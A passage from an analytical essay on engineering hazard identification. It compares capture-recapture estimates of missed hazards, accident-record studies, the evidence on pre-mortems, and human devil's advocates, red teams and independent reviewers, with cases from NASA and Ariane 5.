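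Caseley and colleagues suggest that the lists improved as the work matured, which is plausible because the contractors had more time to think and had developed their designs further. But at the midpoint the two lists together already contained 56 different hazards, more than the final estimate of the total. Some hazards may have disappeared as the designs changed. The contractors may also have merged entries, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two descriptions as the same hazard.

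Matching hazards between the two lists often required judgement. One contractor's "exposure to excessive noise" clearly corresponded to the other's "high audible noise level". It was harder to compare a single entry for "human error" with three separate entries for stress, poor training and poor technical publications. Some apparently simple hazards were on only one list, such as excessive vibration (Contractor 1) and inadequate ventilation (Contractor 2).

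The estimate is sensitive to these decisions. If a stricter auditor had accepted 30 of the 35 matches, the estimated total would have been 54.7, and the number missing from both lists would have risen from 0.9 to 3.7. Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues write in *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods* that no effective metric is yet readily available for comparing the results of different methods on a given accident scenario.

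The contractors sometimes disagreed about the severity of hazards they had both found. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards (66 per cent), and differed by one grade on seven, two grades on three and three grades on two. A three-grade difference means that one contractor called a hazard negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Differences between the designs explained most of the disagreements that the investigators looked into. One contractor, for instance, used more toxic materials. But a reviewer who saw only one list would have had no reason to ask about the difference.

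The ministry also used the comparison to tell the winning contractor about some of the hazards it might have missed. The second team's work had already been paid for as part of the competition, and an experienced auditor could match most of the entries quickly. Most projects have only one team and would have to pay for another.

### Hazards that both teams miss

Capture-recapture, like the storage tank calculation, depends on an independence assumption. A hazard that one team finds must be no more likely than any other to appear on the second team's list. In practice, some hazards are much easier than others for everybody to spot.

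Suppose a system has 50 obvious hazards and 50 obscure ones, and each team finds 90 per cent of the obvious hazards but only 10 per cent of the obscure ones. On average, each team lists 50 hazards, and 41 of them are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or 61. The combined lists contain 59 hazards, so the teams would conclude that they had missed two when they had missed 41.

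The extreme case is an assumption that both teams share. If both are certain that a value will never exceed its limit, neither will list the overflow as a hazard. A hazard that both teams miss doesn't affect any of the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate would be the same if there were 20 such hazards. If two of the Ariane partners had listed hazards separately and compared their lists, they would probably have found that neither included an overflow of the horizontal bias value, and been reassured that they agreed.

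Caseley and colleagues are more confident in their comparison because the two contractors had the same requirements, the same standard and similar staff. These similarities make the comparison fairer, because neither contractor had an obvious advantage, but they also make it more likely that both overlooked the same things. A more demanding test would use teams with different training and sources of information, although their lists would be harder to match.

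Disagreement between teams is more informative than agreement. When two competent teams produce hazard lists with little in common, at least one has probably missed many hazards, unless the differences come from wording or design. Close agreement doesn't show that the lists are complete, because similar teams can miss the same hazards.

### What accident records add

Accident investigators can examine the analysis that a company carried out. *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses* (Kaszniak, 2010) takes examples from the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents. "Process hazard analysis" is the chemical industry's general term for HAZOP, FMEA and similar studies, and US regulations have required one for certain highly hazardous processes since the early 1990s. Kaszniak argues that companies still fail to apply the techniques or misapply them, so hazards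 remain "either undetected or unappreciated". The frozen condenser in Denmark was an unappreciated hazard.

Some of the companies may have had no hazard analysis to misapply. *Causes of Process Safety Incidents*, the consultancy Primatech's summary of 68 of the board's investigations, reports that only about 40 per cent of the incidents involved processes covered by the federal process safety rules. Some of the other companies may have analysed their hazards voluntarily, but we can't assume that they did.

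Duguid (2008) compiled a database of 1,000 major incidents for *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* and found an "unsatisfactory or absent" HAZOP in 38 per cent of them. The proportion fell from 60 per cent in 1940–1969 to 27 per cent in 2000–2005. From the 1970s onward, it fell from 40 to 15 per cent in the petroleum industry, but only from 45 to 43 per cent in the chemical industry. Duguid takes the petroleum figures as a sign of how effective HAZOP can be.

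His category combines plants that had a poor HAZOP with plants that had none, so the decline may largely reflect wider use of the method. Engineers at the British company ICI developed HAZOP only in 1963, so most plants in the earliest group could not have used it. Duguid comes closer to measuring omissions when he estimates that an adequate HAZOP would have caught 70 per cent of the design errors behind incidents with inadequate safety design. This too is a judgement made after the event, and it is more optimistic than Suokas and Pyy's finding that design errors were among the hardest contributors to identify.

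For the ways in which analyses go wrong, the best descriptions come from practitioners. Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, list ten common omissions from their work as consultants, though they don't say how often each occurs. Several are assumptions that a team might never write down:

- Teams dismiss a severe accident as "double jeopardy" because it would need several independent failures at once. The failures may not be independent, as the tank with the shared sensor showed.
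- Teams record "potential overpressurization" and stop there. A vessel at 1.3 times its maximum allowable pressure may survive with some damage, while one at 3.5 times that pressure will almost certainly fail catastrophically.
- Teams count a relief valve as protection without asking where it releases its contents, which could be next to people or a source of ignition.
- Teams work without records of recent modifications, so they analyse a plant that no longer exists.

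Miller and Lakhani suggest that a team facing a severe scenario should assume the bad outcome happens, even if nobody can name an initiating cause, and ask how people could detect it and limit the damage. A pre-mortem starts from a similar premise.

In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) writes that, in his experience of leading HAZOP studies, the two most common problems are too little time and the lack of a proper design review beforehand. Without that review, the team may base its causes and consequences on incorrect assumptions about how the plant will operate. He also describes design engineers who answer every question by explaining why the problem can't happen. Yet he allows a team short of time to agree at the outset that some failures are too unlikely to consider. That is sensible if the team records each exclusion and its reason so that a later reviewer can challenge it, but an unrecorded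 exclusion becomes an unstated assumption.

Consultants also disagree about how much a good analysis can find. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017) estimates that most analyses address less than 10 per cent of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. Their firm, the Process Improvement Institute, claims that a well-run HAZOP finds nearly all major accident scenarios if the client lets the team study these periods too. The firm sells such studies and gives no count that an outsider could check. But Taylor and colleagues' results support the general point, since their team found far more once it had the operating procedures, and Duguid found that 45 per cent of major incidents happened outside normal operation.

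Accident records give a poor estimate of how much the average analysis misses, because most hazards that a team finds and engineers control never cause an accident. Suppose analysts find 90 of a plant's 100 hazards, and the resulting safeguards make each of those 90 only a twentieth as likely to cause an accident as a missed hazard. The ten missed hazards will then cause about 69 per cent of the accidents. An investigator who looked only at accidents might conclude that the analysts missed about two-thirds of the hazards rather than a tenth.

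The US National Academies suggest that investigators also look at the safety analyses of similar facilities. If the analysts there also failed to anticipate the same chain of events, investigators should be wary of concluding in hindsight that it was obvious. This adds analyses from facilities that have not had the accident, but it has the same weakness as the contractor comparison, because a whole industry can hold the same false assumption.

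## Pre-mortems

People in a pre-mortem assume that the failure has already happened and can draw on anything they know to explain it, including details of budgets, managers and users that no diagram of the system contains. Teams that use HAZOP, FMEA or fault trees instead look for possible causes of failure in a description of the system.

### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues devised the method for project teams. As Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes it, the exercise has five steps:

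1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, the members work alone and write down every reason they can think of, especially things they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Each member reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round the room until they have recorded them all.
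5. After the meeting, the project manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy follow more detailed instructions from their association, the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). The facilitator describes a failure so bad that team members would avoid each other's eyes in the street. Nobody may talk during the writing, which can last 20 minutes and ends when fewer than a fifth of the team are writing at the same time. The whole team then works out a response to every risk, a job that Klein leaves to the project manager. EFCOG suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. It also advises holding the session early, before people can mistake a risk for criticism of a colleague.

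### Certainty and permission to doubt

Announcing the failure could help a team because certainty changes what people think of. A confident engineer who is asked what might go wrong can answer that nothing will, but if the leader says that the project did fail, the engineer has to supply a cause. Psychologists use the term prospective hindsight for imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), add that announcing the failure saves the team from arguing about how likely it is.

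The exercise may also make doubt socially acceptable. Klein thinks many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice their reservations during planning. McDermott (2023) saw this reluctance at a class Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events. In a pre-mortem, finding fault with the plan is the task, so a critic no longer looks disloyal.

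Klein's best example fits this social explanation. In a session on software for military air-campaign planners, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field and would take hours to run when users needed quick results. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. Since he already doubted the software would work in the field and they already had a remedy, they needed an occasion to speak more than help imagining failure.

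If a pre-mortem only makes people feel free to speak, it will reveal only what someone in the room already suspects. It can reveal a premise nobody has noticed only if treating the failure as certain makes people think of something new. How a team should run the exercise also depends on why it works. If the benefit comes mainly from people feeling free to speak, an anonymous questionnaire might work nearly as well as a meeting, and an engineer doing a pre-mortem alone would gain little.

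### The 30 per cent claim

Klein cites one study in support of the method, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in 1989. He writes that it found prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins's *The premortem* instead reports that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her co-authors did not assess the quality of the reasons, so they could not have found that people correctly identified more of them.

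In a safety review, a longer list of possible causes of failure may not contain more real ones. Suppose a team lists ten causes, of which five are real. If it lists 13 and the same proportion are real, it finds 30 per cent more real causes. But people may write down the most likely causes first, so the three extra ones could all be far-fetched. The team would then still have five real causes, and the share of its list worth investigating would fall from 50 to 38 per cent.

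Other writers have repeated Klein's version with small changes. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) keeps the word "correctly" but moves it to the end of the sentence. A later version, *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), drops the word but still refers to an ability to identify "the reasons" for future outcomes. EFCOG tells nuclear contractors that "studies" have shown an increase of up to 30 per cent in the ability to identify risks, citing Klein's article, which itself cites only the one study.

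### Lower confidence in the plan

Several experiments measured people's confidence in a plan, which doesn't belong on any of the four levels of evidence because a reviewer can become less confident without naming a new problem.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students in five conditions assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

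Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem* (2020), found a similar drop among 53 students. The students read an email from their university saying that, after a possible security breach, they had five days to change their passwords or lose network access. Some imagined that this plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the pre-mortem group's change in confidence differed from the control group's. The researchers conclude that the method improved idea generation, but they report ratings of confidence and understanding, not counts of ideas.

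Neither experiment shows that the students were right to lose confidence. When people explain why an imagined event happened, they come to think it more likely, even though they know they are imagining it. Psychologists call this explanation bias, and it would lower confidence in a good plan as well as a bad one. A better test would check whether a pre-mortem lowers confidence more in plans that later failed than in plans that later succeeded.

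The recovery in confidence in the lockdown experiment also calls for caution. A team that has listed problems and proposed solutions may feel its renewed confidence is justified, but nobody has tested the solutions yet. In the Danish distillation unit, a partial fix made a dangerous valve fault seem less serious than it was.

### The number and quality of reasons

Results are mixed on whether pre-mortems raise more concerns. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case method, which also directs people towards bad outcomes. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the number of reasons for failure and solutions did not differ significantly between the methods. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did a pre-mortem gave more reasons for failure. The pre-mortem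 may help more when people don't know the plan well, but two experiments are too few to establish that.

In both experiments, people came up with different kinds of reasons depending on which method they used. This difference may be more useful to a safety team than the counts, because a team that has used one method could still learn something from the other.

Evidence at the second level, on whether the concerns are real and important, comes from the experiment in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which Gallop also published with Willy and Bischoff in 2016. As Collins describes the design, the experimenters randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which detonates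 near a target, to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse. It came from a historical case, so the experimenters knew what had gone wrong.

A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at identifying the historical project's "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic problems that people had missed at the time. The teams only proposed changes, so the experiment doesn't reach the third level, a changed design or decision.

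This is the most relevant experiment for a safety review because it used practitioners, independent scoring and a comparison with real events. The sample is smaller than it looks, because participants worked in teams of four to six, which made only 17 to 25 teams, or about ten for each technique. The scoring also favoured creative risks, so an ordinary hazard such as a corroded pipe might not count as a quality risk, even though it can be just as deadly as a surprising one.

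The comparison with brainstorming is also a problem. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that people produce fewer unique ideas when brainstorming in a group than when working individually. In Klein's procedure, people write alone before anyone speaks. If Gallop's pre-mortem teams did this while the brainstorming teams talked from the start, silent writing could explain much of the pre-mortem's advantage. A HAZOP leader could then get the same benefit by having everyone write alone for five minutes before the discussion.

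Keysor and colleagues compared individual and group pre-mortems with 43 students and found no significant difference in how much confidence fell. This is consistent with the idea that treating failure as certain has an effect even on a person working alone. But the sample was small, and students judging a password email had no manager to offend, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a pre-mortem helps nervous employees to speak.

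### From reasons to action

The most encouraging evidence about what people do after a pre-mortem comes from a field course. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech (52 in a later account) worked in small teams on six unfamiliar challenges. Each team used a short version of the pre-mortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to fixate while solving problems, and took no longer overall.

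This experiment comes closer than the others to the fourth level, less harm, because the researchers measured what happened when people carried out their plans. However, the errors were fouls on a challenge course, and the cadets acted on their plans almost at once. Engineers may wait years to learn whether a design is safe, and other people usually operate it.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found much less benefit in a far larger sample of 2,345 people. They ran a small pilot and three preregistered studies, committing to their plans for those studies in advance. In the studies, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves health goals. In the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams.

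Participants first made a prediction or set a goal. Those in the pre-mortem group then imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Everyone could then try to improve their prospects, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

The pre-mortem lowered confidence, as in the earlier experiments. But people who imagined failure were more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. Both effects were clearest when compared with people who had imagined success. Most importantly, the pre-mortem group took no more action to improve their results than the other groups.

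This negative evidence at the third level weakens the idea that people who feel less confident will go on to fix their plans. That idea makes the confidence experiments seem more useful than they are. The evidence also suggests that a longer list of reasons may not help if most of them are about bad luck.

There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to engineering teams. First, people predicting basketball results can't control player injuries, so they are sometimes right to blame outside causes, although this applies less to health goals and anagrams. Second, the participants worked alone online, with no colleagues to speak in front of and no project manager responsible for acting on the list. The studies therefore test prospective hindsight without the social part of Klein's method. They are evidence against the claim that imagining failure is enough by itself, but they don't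 show whether a well-run team would do better.

In a design review, an outside cause often points to an assumption the team controls. Suppose the engineers responsible for the storage tank with the shared sensor hold a pre-mortem, and one writes that the supplier delivered a faulty batch of sensors. A faulty sensor leads directly to an overfill only because the controller and the trip both depend on it, and the team chose that design. So whenever someone names an outside cause, the leader should ask what the team believed about its own design that turned out to be false. Here, the team believed that the trip would still work when level control failed.

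*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a similar question in a pre-mortem prompt for forecasting language models. The model has to imagine that the consensus forecast was badly wrong and identify the false assumption, once for a forecast that was too high and once for one that was too low. A design team could likewise explain both an imagined success and an imagined failure, which might reduce explanation bias.

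The team also needs to assign someone to act on each reason. EFCOG's version partly does this by having the team write a response under every risk before leaving the room. No published experiment seems to have tested whether these additions lead to more corrective action.

### Pre-mortems in real projects

EFCOG's report contains the largest field record. Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, held 39 pre-mortems over almost eight years and listed 1,232 risks. Sessions took about three hours on average and produced between 11 and 60 risks each, with an average of 32. EFCOG concludes that pre-mortems find risks "far more efficiently than other techniques".

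The EFCOG paper gives no times for the other techniques, so readers can't check how pre-mortems compare with them on speed. Its calculated rate for projects is one risk, with a response, every five and a half minutes of meeting time, regardless of how many people attend. With ten people, 34 risks in three hours would be about 1.1 per person-hour. The Danish distillation team found nearly three new hazards per person-hour. Project risks and plant hazards aren't equivalent, and the EFCOG figure includes time spent on responses, but the comparison doesn't suggest that pre-mortems are unusually fast.

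The projects' risk registers contained 425 risks, of which 313, or 74 per cent, came from pre-mortems. The other 112 came from later, conventional reviews, in which teams went through each activity, such as design or construction. These figures can't show which method finds more risks, because the pre-mortem always came first and so collected the obvious ones. The later reviews might have found most of the 313 if the teams had done them first.

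EFCOG also compares the severity of risks found in pre-mortems with that of risks found in later reviews. It reports the same breakdown for both, with 13 per cent high, 41 per cent moderate, 40 per cent low and 6 per cent force majeure (extraordinary outside events). The identical figures could be a coincidence or a chart repeated by mistake, so the comparison deserves little weight.

These are mainly risks to the success of a project. The facilitator's story of failure is about missed deadlines, overspending and lawsuits, not an explosion or a release of radiation. EFCOG (2025) still lists the pre-mortem as a best practice, but under project delivery rather than safety. Its 2017 report says a pre-mortem must not be a project's only risk assessment.

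Bettin and colleagues show more clearly how a pre-mortem can expose an unstated assumption. Their team of six was designing a service that would lend tablets through rural libraries and connect people with little computer experience to human tutors. In two sessions totaling an hour and a half, they listed 30 ways the service could fail and 33 possible solutions. They judged that 15 of the solutions were new to everyone on the team.

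One imagined failure was a librarian who made the device sound difficult to use. In discussing this, the team realised that they had worked only with librarians who were already enthusiastic about the tutoring programme, and had designed for people who would make the system work. To support lenders who were unfamiliar with the programme or lacked confidence with technology, they proposed help materials for librarians and a demonstration mode. The whole team had shared the assumption, so the pre-mortem did more than let a silent critic speak up. However, the case has no comparison group, and Veinott, a co-author, led the sessions. She also worked on the lockdown and password experiments and supervised the Michigan Tech comparisons with the worst-case method, so much of the research on pre-mortems comes from one circle of researchers.

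Another advantage is that a team can hold a pre-mortem with only a rough plan, whereas Bettin and colleagues point out that an FMEA isn't feasible until designers know what the components will be. They don't claim that a pre-mortem is complete, and for high-hazard work they recommend it as a complement to more deliberate methods, not a substitute.

Government users have an additional problem with keeping records. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describe a couple of dozen reviews of US military concepts and strategies by an outside team that Miller led from 2002 to 2007. They report that the team and its sponsors always learned something new from a pre-mortem. But they worry that the results could leak or that opponents could use them to weaken a plan, so they hold their sessions quietly and keep no written record. This may help people speak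 freely, but it suits safety reviews poorly because an unrecorded assumption becomes unstated again once the participants forget it or change jobs. A safety team could instead record every reason without naming the person who gave it.

No controlled trial of pre-mortems with human participants seems to have appeared from 2022 to 2026. It also seems that no one has published a count of the hazards that a pre-mortem added to an engineering safety review. The case for using pre-mortems in these reviews therefore rests on evidence from planning exercises and project management.

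A trial of pre-mortems with safety professionals should be feasible. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, recruited 71 analysts at a conference, more than half of the national risk analysts in one European country, along with 118 master's students. In about 40 minutes, participants heard an explanation of decision-making biases and worked through a case adapted from the decision to launch Challenger. Afterwards both groups showed less confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Everyone received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice. Experimenters could test pre-mortems in a similar session by giving teams a design whose later failures are known. Half of the teams would do a pre-mortem, and the other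 half would spend the same time on a second conventional analysis.

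## Red teams and independent reviewers

In a pre-mortem, people criticise a plan they helped to make, so a belief the whole team shares can go unchallenged. Organisations can instead appoint critics from inside or outside the team. What these critics find depends on their skill, what information the project team gives them, and whether anyone has to answer them.

### Who appoints the critics and who answers them

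Besides a red team, an organisation can use a devil's advocate, a group member the leader tells to argue against the plan. It can also use an independent reviewer, who checks the argument that the system is safe, often by reading the safety case and its evidence. Arrangements vary, but the usual ones are as follows.

| | Devil's advocate | Red team | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The group's leader | A manager above the project, or the customer | The customer, a regulator or the company's safety department |
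| What they may see | Whatever the group sees | The plans, test results and staff that the project makes available | The safety argument and its evidence |
| Whom they report to | The group | The manager who appointed them | The person who accepts the risk |
| What happens to their findings | The group answers at once, often without a record | The project accepts or rejects each one | The authors have to answer before approval, if the rules say so |

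These differences affect which assumptions each critic can find. For the storage tank whose controller and trip share a sensor, a devil's advocate could question whether the trip is reliable, but would be using the same drawings as everyone else. A reviewer would learn of the shared sensor only if the safety case mentioned it. A red team with permission to inspect the plant could find the shared sensor by tracing the cable, but might not choose that cable to trace.

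### Experiments on assigned dissent

Researchers have tested devil's advocates far more than red teams or independent reviewers. A devil's advocate only criticises a plan, but many of the experiments also include dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of these methods since 1969. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. Participants were mostly students in the experiments and mostly managers in the case studies.

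In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with consensus, in which a group talks until its members agree. Fjermestad cites their results as evidence that either form of organised conflict can improve decisions. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied middle managers who were advancing quickly. Groups that used either method made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Their members said they had re-examined their own assumptions more, but were less willing to accept the group's decision.

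That reluctance matters in engineering, where the people who lose an argument about a design may have to carry out the changes. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports a similar drawback: groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction. In a hidden profile, each member knows something the others don't, and the group can find the best answer only by combining what they know. With the tank, for example, one engineer might know which sensor feeds the controller and another might know which feeds the trip. The benefit of a devil's advocate may also shrink when the profile is harder to uncover, which is when a safety team would need it most.

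Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis similarly found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). They add that disagreement before a discussion tends to improve decisions, but that the benefit quickly disappears when conflict becomes intense.

Two experiments examined assumptions more directly. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. With only 12 or 13 groups per method, the experiment had less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a difference of one standard deviation, which is very large. In *Multicultural Groups*, 45 groups of four wrote down the assumptions behind their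 advice on a business problem. Groups that used more constructive conflict wrote more valid and important assumptions, though more capable groups may have both argued more constructively and produced better assumptions.

These findings support devil's advocacy at the second level of evidence, which is that the concerns it raises are real and important, at least for business problems. The experiments don't show that an advocate can find an assumption nobody in the group has noticed.

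### Critics who mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues asked whether a critic has to believe the criticism. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), an extract from her book, describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments attributed to other participants but written by the experimenters. Two of these supposed participants agreed with the real one that the award should be low. In some groups a third, B, argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was B's own opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, which the researchers counted and sorted into original thoughts and paraphrases of what others had said.

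An earlier comparison had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed. They compared a genuine dissenter with three devil's advocates: one who held the assigned view, one who held the opposite view, and one whose opinion nobody knew. People who heard the genuine dissenter did better than those who heard any of the devil's advocates.

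*Creating contrarian teams*, a Business Standard extract from a book on group decisions, argues that devil's advocacy works only if the dissenter means what she says. The most surprising result in Nemeth's experiment is the one for the advocate who agreed with the assigned view. It suggests that sincerity isn't enough once the group knows the role was assigned. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

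These findings are consistent with the earlier experiments. Schweiger and colleagues compared having an assigned critic with having none, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with someone who actually disagreed. An assigned critic can therefore be better than no critic but still a poor substitute for a real one.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone initially preferred the same option, while others had a majority and a minority. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. Confidence was an important part of the explanation. The drop in confidence after a pre-mortem may therefore be useful if it leads a team to look for evidence against its plan.

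A good decision takes more than disagreement. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, studied 48 groups of four students. Dissent widened the range of views the groups considered, while pausing to recap the discussion step by step helped them combine those views. A red team could do the same by stopping at intervals to list what each side now believes and what evidence would settle the difference.

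An organisation can recruit a sincere dissenter only on a question that it knows is open. This limits the obvious advice for a safety review, which is to choose critics who already doubt the design or know something the team doesn't. In Nemeth's experiment, everyone knew the size of the award was in dispute. But nobody on Ariane 5 seems to have doubted that horizontal bias would stay within its limit, so the project had no dissenter to invite. A devil's advocate told to attack every unprotected variable might at least have asked for the trajectory data.

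Nemeth describes one way to make assigned criticism more serious. After an investment firm decides to buy a stock, it requires a memo arguing that the decision is wrong. The author spends several days writing the memo and has to answer questions about it. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, Nemeth calls this a kind of clone of authentic dissent. An engineer could write a similar memo against a safety case, though Nemeth doesn't compare decisions made with and without one.

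### Structured techniques in US intelligence

Intelligence agencies have used devil's advocates and rival teams for years. Both are structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and reduce bias. US agencies adopted these techniques more widely after their mistaken judgments about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

In 2014 researchers at RAND found that none of the agencies they contacted routinely measured whether structured analytic techniques improved analysis. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, therefore read a sample of reports. They found explicit use of the techniques in 18 of 63 (29 per cent): 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, and 8 of 20 papers on selected topics from the CIA and the Defense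 Intelligence Agency.

Papers that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments more clearly. In many of the others, analysts expected current trends to continue without questioning why. Artner and colleagues used a pilot sample and did not check which papers turned out to be right. Analysts who chose a structured technique may also have had more time, or a subject that suited it.

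In one assessment, the CIA used a method called Team A/Team B, in which two teams develop competing explanations. It didn't tell readers whether the analysts really disagreed or had only taken sides for the exercise. That difference matters given Nemeth's results, so a red team's report should distinguish objections its members believe from those they raised only to test the argument.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments from 2000. Structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, a technique for comparing rival hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Some academic studies found that a devil's advocate made people more confident in the view they already preferred. A group that answers weak objections may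 take its success as proof that it was right.

Method can't make up for missing knowledge either. *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that generic techniques such as checking key assumptions don't help an analyst understand how a foreign government works. In engineering, an outsider who doesn't know how a sensor fails may not realise which assumptions about it to question.

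### NASA after the 1999 Mars losses

NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in 1999, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander. In response, the agency's head, Daniel Goldin, appointed a team to review its whole approach to exploring Mars with robots. SpaceDaily's *Mars Gets Independent Assessment* (2000) reported that the team began with 16 experienced engineers, scientists and executives. The team's chairman, Thomas Young, was a retired vice president of Lockheed Martin, the company that built both spacecraft.

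According to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), the team carried out detailed reviews at the agency's headquarters, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and Lockheed Martin, and held informal sessions with people who worked on the programme. It had just over two months, starting on 7 January 2000 and briefing Goldin on 14 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* called the result "scathing" and said it blamed preventable errors, so the chairman's background doesn't appear to have softened the team's findings.

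NASA immediately set up a reserve fund for unexpected costs, delayed one of two planned missions by two years and put one official in charge of Mars exploration. This is evidence at the third level, a changed decision. But two very public losses had already put the agency under pressure, and a team that reported the same findings before the losses might have had less effect.

NASA also re-examined Mars Odyssey, an orbiter due for launch in April 2001. The journalist Graham Warwick described the changes shortly before launch. One incorrect software parameter had caused the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, so NASA had Odyssey's critical software parameters independently verified. It also raised the planned altitude of the capture orbit from 226 to 300 kilometres, collected more navigation data and allowed for a final course correction as late as seven hours before orbit entry.

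Checking the parameters guards against the mistake NASA already knew about, while the higher orbit leaves room for a navigation error whatever its cause. A red team can be useful without identifying every false assumption. It can also ask how large an error would lose the spacecraft, and recommend more margin if a small error would be enough.

*Report on Mars Odyssey Independent Assessment Team Activities* (Barto, 2001) describes a much smaller team with a much narrower task. A programmable chip had failed on another spacecraft, and five specialists had to work out what this meant for Odyssey. Barto joined the team in the week of 26 March, less than two weeks before launch. JPL and Lockheed Martin supplied the material for the review. Such a team can answer a precise question quickly, but nobody should take its answer as an assessment of the whole spacecraft.

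### The Genesis red team

NASA's Genesis mission, launched in August 2001 to collect solar wind particles, shows how a red team can fail. When its capsule returned to Earth on 8 September 2004, the parachutes did not open and it crashed in the Utah desert. Small switches should have sensed the capsule slowing down in the atmosphere and started the parachute sequence, but the design had them backwards.

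NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* found that four processes had failed before launch. The designers inverted the switches, the design review missed the error, the tests and inspections missed it too, and the red team did not notice that they were inadequate. The managers and the red team believed the circuit was a "heritage" design, meaning one carried over from an earlier spacecraft, and that such designs needed less scrutiny. Ariane 5's engineers had made a similar assumption about software from Ariane 4.

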